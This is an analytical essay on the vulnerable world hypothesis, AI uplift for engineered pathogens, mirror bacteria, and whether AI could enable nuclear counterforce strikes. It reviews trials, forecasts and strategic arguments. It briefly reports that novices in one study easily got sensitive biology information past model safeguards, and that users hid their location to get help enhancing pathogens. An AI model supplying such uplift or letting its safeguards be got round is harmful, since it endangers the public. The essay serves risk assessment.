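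Sotos keeps *E* constant. In an unfinished draft, *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) object that equipment gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. They let the number of actors grow exponentially and give each a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The accumulated probability then climbs from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years, which they call a "dangerous decade".

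Two mistakes in the draft make the probability of catastrophe rise too quickly. Shovelain and Turchin say the number of actors doubles every two years, but the formula they plot has it growing about 2.7-fold in that time. They also multiply the latest number of actors by all the years elapsed, as if every actor had been there from the start. For the probability to rise from 1.4% to 98.7%, the accumulated risk must grow about 300-fold, which takes just over eight doublings, or more than sixteen years at two years per doubling.

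Their more important point still holds after this correction. As long as *N* keeps doubling, not knowing *p* and *s* affects when the danger arrives much more than whether it does. If *p* were ten times lower than feared, the danger would arrive only a little over three doublings later, or about seven years. But *N* can't double for ever, and people with cheap equipment don't automatically have the skill to use it. Shovelain and Turchin add that a smaller disaster might halt technological progress before a larger one became possible.

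### Is there a black ball in the urn?

None of these models shows that small groups are becoming deadlier. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that they are in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series in which individuals and small groups did increasing damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the futurist Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, nuclear weapons matched the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do.

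This is good evidence against a gradual slide into vulnerability, but much weaker evidence against a black ball, which would come as a jump. In the easy nukes story, a graph of the damage done by small groups would have shown nothing unusual until someone set off the first bomb. But anyone who answers Hanson this way can't also cite a rising trend in support of the hypothesis. They have to rely on thought experiments and on evidence about particular technologies, of which engineered pathogens are the most important.

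Continued invention doesn't have to end in ruin, even if every draw from the urn carries some risk. If every draw has the same chance *b* of being black, the chance of having drawn a black ball after *n* draws is 1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows, however small *b* is. But a protective invention can lower *b* for later draws, as advances in medicine make some germs less dangerous. If *b* starts at 1% and halves with every draw, the total risk over an endless series of draws is only about 2%, though real risk won't fall so neatly.

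Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close once people find an affordable defence, and he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He also revises his urn metaphor, giving the balls textures that hint at their colour and tying some together with elastic bands. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect technology to protect as well as endanger, but they judge that a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years.

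The most natural evidence for a sceptic to cite is that civilisation has survived all its inventions so far. Suppose there have been 300 major inventions and none was ruinous. If each had carried a 1% risk, the chance of a clean record would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a risk much above 1% is hard to believe. But a 1% risk is barely compatible with the record, and a hundred more inventions at that risk would carry a 63% chance of ruin. The calculation also assumes that future inventions will resemble past ones.

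The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias. If black balls always killed everyone, every living observer would see a past without any, however common they were. Bostrom gives a related example in a note on worse global warming. If the climate had been sensitive enough to carbon dioxide for this to happen, the high levels of the distant past would probably have prevented human civilisation from arising.

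This bias is strong only for extinction, however. An invention that killed 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold, would leave 85% to record it, so the lack of any such case on record is real though modest evidence. The record is also clean only if we count just the civilisations destroyed by their own inventions. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions that enabled ocean travel and conquest were a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

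His claim that humanity was merely lucky is harder to support. He cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but acknowledges that scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think war was always very unlikely. Milan Ćirković remarks in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science.

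The larger complaint of Ćirković, an astronomer, is that the urn metaphor treats invention as essentially random. New technologies grow out of existing ones through many steps of design and testing, so he thinks researchers could map the tree of possible technologies and find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares the task to repairing a car. An owner who knows nothing about engines might despair at tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic knows what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail.

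The comparison makes mapping look easier than it is, because a mechanic has seen thousands of broken cars and nobody has seen a black ball. Ćirković concedes that a technology nobody has predicted may have little connection with present knowledge, but he puts the burden of proof on those who say that mapping is impossible. Mapping would also require secrecy, because a good map of the easiest routes to mass killing would help the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself create danger by producing such information. A partial map, shared with very few people, might still be worth having.

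### Fragility without a black ball

Civilisation could also collapse without drawing a black ball. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that ordinary white and grey balls may pile up until the whole structure becomes fragile. A traditional family farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals. A modern one may depend on satellites, chip factories, remote servers and software for ordering supplies. If a system needs every one of its parts, and part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability

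1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)(1 − *F*₃)…

The chance of a failure grows with the number of parts, just as the chance of an attack grows with the number of potential attackers. If 100 parts each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5%, the same as for the 10,000 potential attackers.

Manheim adds that companies have too little reason to prevent such failures, since a company that collapses doesn't pay for the damage to everyone else. Some dependence is also hidden. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to diversify their suppliers discovered that all their sources of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Moderate spending on safety might even make the eventual collapse worse, because failures would become rarer and people would build larger and more interconnected systems before the next one.

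He hypothesises that if technology develops indefinitely, a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He acknowledges that this requires three assumptions: efficiency must continue to take priority over resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming or transport; growth must not produce such abundance that spare capacity becomes cheap; and weak points must remain hard to find. If any of these is false, the hypothesis fails. A technology explosion might falsify the last two by making spare capacity cheap and faults easy to find, but it might also add complexity faster than failures could expose it.

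A shortage of car paint is far less serious than the death of a tenth of humanity, and Manheim gives no example of a chain of technical failures that came close to killing that many people. His argument does show that fewer murderers and better police would not remove every danger that comes with invention. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues only that a similar process is plausible, in which harms from AI, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth, make one another worse until they amount to a catastrophe.

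### Policing, world government and tyranny

Bostrom sees four possible ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change human motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern the world as a whole. He thinks halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to avoid especially dangerous lines of research.

Bostrom does not expect changing people's motives to reduce the risk much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within several powers of ten, how many attackers it would take to ruin civilisation. Halving the residual reduces it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere across a range of three powers of ten, that removes about 10% of the risk. If the range is six powers of ten, it removes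 about 5%.

Ćirković is more hopeful. He argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies create many of the people who want to destroy the world, so opposing totalitarianism would shrink the residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The fictional example is weak evidence about real killers. Opposing totalitarianism would probably help most while fewer people can attack. Halving *p* lowers the ten-year risk from 9.5% to 4.9% when 10,000 people can attack, but only from 99.995% to 99.3% when a million can.

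For Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

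Even this might not be reliable enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or at least 8,300 people today. A system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight. Civilisation could survive the ruin of eight cities, but not eight releases of a germ that kills billions. The system would also be a problem if it wrongly flagged even one innocent person in a thousand, because that would be 8.3 million people, or a thousand for every real plotter.

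Policing individuals would not stop a first strike, because the danger would come from the states that run the police. Bostrom notes that it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments able to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. He thinks the reliable remedy is global governance strong enough to ban the weapons and inspect every country. This could come from an international institution or from a single superpower that could impose its will in an emergency.

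Surveillance and world government could both produce tyranny. Surveillance would help despots put down rebellions, and if the wrong people captured a world government, there might be no rival country left to show a better way. Waiting until the danger is obvious may not be safe either, because a discovery could first be used within hours or days. Bostrom considers building the surveillance system early and leaving most of it switched off, which he admits would be "turnkey totalitarianism". The designers could make abuse harder by requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone used the system.

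He does not recommend these measures all things considered. He writes that the hypothesis gives a reason for them, roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true, and he leaves most of the reasons against them to others. Hanson objects to leaving those reasons to others, because extreme but unlikely scenarios can also count against stronger government. He thinks scholars should look as hard for its unfamiliar dangers as for its unfamiliar benefits.

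Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that whoever claims to protect "humanity" also decides what humanity's interests are, and they fear that a global security elite would extend existing international hierarchies. Ćirković thinks they misread Bostrom, who proposes controls only in proportion to the threat. But Ćirković shares their concern about surveillance, because creeping totalitarianism could radicalise more people and so enlarge the group that surveillance was meant to contain.

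The harm from surveillance is also less speculative than the harm from a black ball. Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that AI systems for face recognition, censorship and predicting crime already strengthen authoritarian power. These harms would arise even if the urn held nothing worse than what people have already drawn. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might even count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, which includes the permanent blighting of humanity's future.

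That is a strong reason to try narrower measures first, and Bostrom suggests several, including background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These measures could work while a dangerous technology depended on some scarce material, machine or skill, but they would be useless against a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery.

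## Engineered pathogens and attacks by small groups

Biology is the usual example of how a few people might kill on a mass scale because, as Joy stressed, pathogens copy themselves. If every infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of transmission, with no further action by the attacker. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or avoid one another, but the number of victims still depends little on the attacker's effort or budget.

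Engineered pathogens are the closest real counterpart to Bostrom's "easy nukes" because the main barrier to making them has been skill rather than scarce materials. If that skill became common, safety would depend on controlling materials and on how few people want to kill indiscriminately.

### Ability and motive

In the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that few people have had both the ability and the motive to release a plague. Someone with the ability probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, while someone who wants to murder strangers seldom has the training or the patience. Amodei suspects that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated.

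He fears that AI could end this mismatch. He imagines a model guiding a person of average ability through a technical project over weeks or months, much as a support line helps a customer repair a computer. The disturbed loner would then be able to do what the virologist can, but would lack the virologist's reasons for restraint.

Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one became possible. But he thinks the chances, added up across millions of people and a few years, amount to a serious risk of a major attack that could cause millions of casualties.

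The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that most violent loners are erratic, and few may have the patience for months of laboratory work, even with help. An epidemic could also infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims, and offers nothing to people with military fantasies. He replies that this is flimsy protection, because motives change and ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have put great time and effort into their plans. Like Rees, he adds that a single attack could be enough.

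### Aum Shinrikyo and a nearly empty record

Righetti (2025) writes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that attacks with biological weapons have been very rare, and that experts still dispute how high the risk is now. Amodei gives three examples of people who had both ability and motive: Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks; and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds more. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei thinks they were unable to make or obtain.

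Aum fits his argument well. The cult wanted mass death and had plenty of money and members with scientific training. It had also tried biological weapons, but they killed nobody. This may show that such weapons are hard to make even for a determined organisation with scientists, or that the cult lacked the right expertise, which AI might supply. Both explanations could be partly right, since better technical advice would not have cured bad management or the difficulty of working in secret.

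The anthrax attacks fit less well. If Ivins was responsible, a career microbiologist chose a disease that does not spread from person to person. He may have been unable to start an epidemic, as Amodei supposes, or may not have wanted to.

Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have doctorates in laboratory biology and that roughly a fifth of them, or 30,000, could make a virus. If one in 100,000 of those 30,000 people tried each year, there would be about nine attempts in thirty years. Far fewer are known, so skilled biologists probably try much less often than that. Amodei's argument is about unskilled people, and the historical record provides almost no evidence of how often they would try if they could.

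### Knowledge

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using an AI system. An attacker needs knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and the intention to kill. Of these, AI can most easily supply knowledge, and most studies of uplift measure only that.

AI has already overtaken experts on tests of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test measures knowledge of how to solve practical problems in laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. NTI, a security organisation, reports that models from Google and Anthropic now also outperform the experts.

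Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested what beginners could do with AI models, which a model's own score doesn't show. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems that needed no laboratory. Some novices could use several leading models, while others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

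On four of the eight sets, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with experts who had no AI, and the novices with AI scored higher on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to experts. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that people who learned to use them better could have gained more.

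### Hands-on skill

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group used only the internet, and the other also used leading AI models with some safety filters off. Participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

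Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

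So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. However, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately, whereas a real attacker would have to arrange everything and join the steps together. Even the people who finished had therefore not shown that they could make a weapon.

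Two smaller trials in real laboratories were inconclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried a basic procedure. Anthropic ran the other trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, lists ten participants for the Los Alamos trial, which showed a trend in favour of AI, and eight for Anthropic's, which found no evidence of uplift.

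Many people took the large trial as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how acquired by doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined this conclusion in November, using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It looked at one task that began with a planning step and ended with work at the bench. In the original count, 56 people with AI had got the first part of the plan right, but only 12 finished the task, so poor bench skills seemed to be the problem. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked, often because the AI had given the others bad advice. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

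The 29 may have been more careful than the others, so 41% could be too high for novices in general. But part of the barrier was the quality of the AI's advice, which can improve much faster than people's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. This is an informed opinion based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, rather than a measurement. The trial's low completion rates are evidence against it, since most beginners failed with or without AI, but the trial lasted only eight weeks and a persistent attacker could keep trying for longer.

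### Developers' assessments and trained users

Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested substantial uplift in several areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. The comparison of uplift studies lists a ratio of 2.53 for that model and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4. These ratios compare scores for written plans, and a plan that scores 2.5 times as high is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work. The laboratory trial, which included both models, found no uplift that large.

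One of the latest assessments is more reassuring, but its evidence is weaker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The developer concluded that neither model materially helps novices. However, the result was not statistically significant, and one participant's unusual score distorted it. The trial was also designed to compare the two models with each other, so it is poorly suited to testing whether either is better than an ordinary internet search.

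Nearly all these studies test beginners, but people with some training may be more dangerous. They can ask more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed the benefit of AI on one task, but all their participants were near-novices. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for work on trials of experts to begin now, and says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

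The known cases of worrying use also involve trained people. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic disclosed five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) adds that the users had hidden their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. This doesn't prove that any of them meant to kill, since a scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude would have an innocent reason to hide their location. But if AI mainly helps people who are already skilled, the danger comes less from Amodei's loner than from states, organised groups and the occasional skilled individual like Ivins.

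### What forecasters make of the evidence

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert put it at 0.3% a year. The survey then described thirteen capabilities that AI might gain. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% a year if AI matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, and some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. The generalists gave similar answers. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 3%, and one of 1.5% to about 14%.

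Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. When the researchers ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. Read literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. But because most of them thought this was at least five years away, they may have pictured an AI far more capable than o3, and might have answered differently about o3 itself.

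The survey also asked about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models also remained under their developers' control with strong protection against misuse, and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The lower figure assumes that these safeguards work as described and are widely applied. However, Amodei notes that in January 2026 American federal law did not require this screening, and some AI companies had no filters for biological weapons. The filters add close to 5% to the running costs of some Anthropic models, which gives competitors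 a reason to do without them.

In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of the large laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%.

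After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% a year. The question covered more than terrorism, since it included accidental releases and outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

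The two surveys are hard to reconcile, because real laboratory success should be much stronger evidence of danger than a test score. In the earlier survey, success on a written test multiplied the experts' estimate by five. In the later one, forecasters imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median estimate only about doubled, to 0.7%. The samples differed, but the most likely explanation is that many of the experts had treated the written test as a sign of practical ability, and the actual trial showed that it was a poor sign.

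The fall to 0.2% reflects the performance of mid-2025 models. The forecasters expected slow progress after that, predicting that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about newer models, these forecasts may prove too low, as the forecasts about the virology test did.

### From laboratory skill to deaths

Righetti models how extra skill might lead to more attacks by individuals or very small groups. He divides the population by training and estimates how many people in each group could make a virus and how many would try. He then asks what would change if AI coached people in both laboratory work and planning, with no new safeguards. In the table, each arrow runs from the present estimate to the one with AI. The last column is the product of the others and gives the expected number of attempts by people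 with the necessary skill.

| Group | Size | Able to make a virus | Would try each year, per million | Skilled attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |

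The total rises from about one skilled attempt every 60 years to one every five years. Biologists with doctorates account for about half the attempts at first but a tenth with AI, because the other groups are much larger. Righetti then excludes attackers whom the authorities would stop and the roughly four in five attacks that would not grow into an epidemic. His estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. The median estimate of the eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed his work rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

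Righetti assumes that a biologist with a doctorate is 30 times as likely as an untrained person to try to make a virus, which conflicts with Amodei's idea that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Both could be right if untrained people rarely try because they know they would fail. In that case, AI could raise their rate of attempts far more than the doubling Righetti allows for, and his estimate would be too low.

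He would consider AI laboratory coaching effective if a trial showed that it enabled at least an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus. The 2025 trial found no increase, but its margin of error was just wide enough to include an increase of that size.

Even Righetti's higher figure is for an epidemic much smaller than a global catastrophe. He expects an epidemic of this kind to kill about 2.5 million people, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. Ten million is about 0.12% of humanity, and a global catastrophe would have to kill 83 times as many, or 830 million. If the chance of an event is inversely proportional to the square root of its death toll, a yearly risk of 1.5% at 100,000 deaths implies a risk of about 0.016% at 830 million.

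A pathogen much worse than any now known would change this calculation. If AI also helped to discover new viruses, Righetti's estimate of expected deaths would rise from 14,000 a year to 50,000. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reports that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses, and argues for several layers of defence before the technology matures. A new virus is not necessarily dangerous, and designing a pathogen that spreads well and kills most of its victims is much harder than copying one from nature. But the difficulty is largely a lack of knowledge, which is what a technology explosion would make easiest to obtain.

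### Mirror bacteria

Unusually, scientists identified the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone had made them. The molecules of living things differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the mirror-image forms. Enzymes recognise other molecules by their shape, so the enzymes that normally break down living matter might not work on it. In the worst case Amodei describes, mirror bacteria multiply uncontrollably and crowd out all other life.

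In 2024, a group of prominent scientists warned about mirror bacteria in a letter and a detailed report, judging that such bacteria could plausibly exist within "the next one to few decades". Amodei says it is very uncertain whether anyone could make them and what they would do, but he thinks that AI far more capable than today's might make them possible sooner.

Some of the scientists behind the warning had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. The group asked other researchers not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work unless strong evidence of safety emerged. They did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and might make longer-lasting medicines. The appeal has no legal force, so in 2026 restraint still depends largely on whether researchers and funders choose to honour it.

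That may be enough for now, because very few laboratories could attempt the work, and a government would gain little from a weapon that threatened its own population as much as the enemy's. The case also supports Ćirković's view that researchers can sometimes identify a dangerous branch of technology before they reach it. Anyone who wants to destroy the world can read the warning too, but can't act on it without highly skilled scientists. That protection would weaken if AI could do the scientists' work.

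## Nuclear weapons, first strikes and proliferation

A government that would gain little from a plague might badly want a way to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The obstacle is second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, which makes starting a nuclear war suicidal while both sides have it.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons protect a weak state. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945 it would have needed a powerful ally for that security. Wealth created by AI would therefore not be enough for one nuclear power to conquer another. AI would have to take away the other side's ability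 to retaliate.

That would require a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists the requirements in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). The attacker must find and destroy the submarines at sea and the mobile launchers (large trucks that carry missiles). It must destroy the missiles in underground silos before the defender can launch on warning, which means firing them as soon as sensors detect an attack. It must also shoot down any missiles that survive and are launched. Its leaders must be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

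### Why near-success is not enough

If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines at sea, and the searches are independent, its chance of finding all ten is about 60% (0.95^10). To be 99% sure of finding all ten, it would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in a March 2026 interview that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

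Real searches for submarines would not be independent. If a new sensor either exposed every submarine or failed against all of them, a 95% chance of finding one would also be a 95% chance of finding ten, and the whole fleet would survive in the other 5% of cases.

A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale points out that most submarines are in port then, bombers are on their airfields, and Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. If three submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of finding each, it would have an 86% chance of finding all three, so it would still fail about one time in seven.

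Missile defence could make up for some failures, but it would have to be extremely good. If one submarine launched 200 warheads and the defence had a 99% chance of stopping each, two would get through on average. The chance of stopping all 200 would be about 13%.

Strategists disagree about how much retaliation a government would risk. Winter-Levy explains that most academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the other 10% would devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If leaders think this way, AI could make a first strike more tempting even if some of the enemy's weapons would survive.

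### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest targets. Winter-Levy notes that searchers have to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and that seawater blocks radar. Navies therefore mostly have to listen for submarines, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Engineers have made submarines so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

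Pimpale thinks AI could make the search for submarines affordable by helping to design and produce satellites and underwater drones more cheaply. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and satellites carrying lasers might spot submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Neither kind of satellite could follow a submarine continuously, so drones would have to trail it. He sees the price of enough satellites and drones as a bigger obstacle than the technology.

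In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so that the field makes a century of progress by 2040. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have had its first deployment, but sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life.

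This is a thought experiment rather than a forecast. Pruet and colleagues' most concrete example is the superconducting sensor, which is exceptionally sensitive to the magnetic disturbance caused by a metal hull. AI might help to discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make these sensors more practical at sea, but they report no confirmed breakthrough.

Faster science would not change the physics. A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times as sensitive can detect it only about ten times as far away, and natural magnetic noise may shorten that range. Searchers would still need a great many sensors. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) adds that underwater drones have little power and can't easily communicate. Tracking submarines in real time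 would therefore take better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

Specialists have reached different conclusions about how much easier submarines will become to detect. The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) looked about thirty years ahead and judged that nuclear-armed submarines would probably lose their advantages. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI one by one. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses, improves detection, and only incrementally. His study is the better guide to the next few years, but it can't rule out a sensor that nobody has thought of yet.

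Defenders would also adapt. Stefanick (2025) observes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the technologies used to hunt submarines can also protect them. Defenders could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of an enemy navy.

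But defenders may not adapt in time. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. He thinks the Americans never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, but that the Soviets were slow to respond.

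### Launchers, silos and warning time

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Winter-Levy says the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. A program trained on pictures of launchers, which China displays in parades, could search this material quickly and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bombard.

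Horowitz points out, however, that a launcher can move while the attacker relays its position and a missile flies towards it. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be almost 7 kilometres away after ten minutes and 20 kilometres away after thirty. The area it could be in grows with the square of the time, from about 140 to 1,250 square kilometres, although a launcher confined to roads has fewer places to go.

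Hiding launchers is also cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. A defender could do most of this without matching the attacker's AI. AI might even do more to help hide launchers than to help find them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises RAND scholar Edward Geist's view that AI could become a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective.

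Silos can't move, so destroying them depends on accuracy and speed. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of the explosion's yield, so an attacker that halves its average miss distance can use a weapon one-eighth as powerful. Pimpale argues that missiles accurate to within a few metres could carry warheads so small that a counterforce strike would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the nuclear taboo. His estimate assumes that nobody retaliates.

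Speed matters because the defender may launch its missiles before its silos are hit. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response, but missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten. Since such missiles already exist, he considers speed the part of a first strike that depends least on AI.

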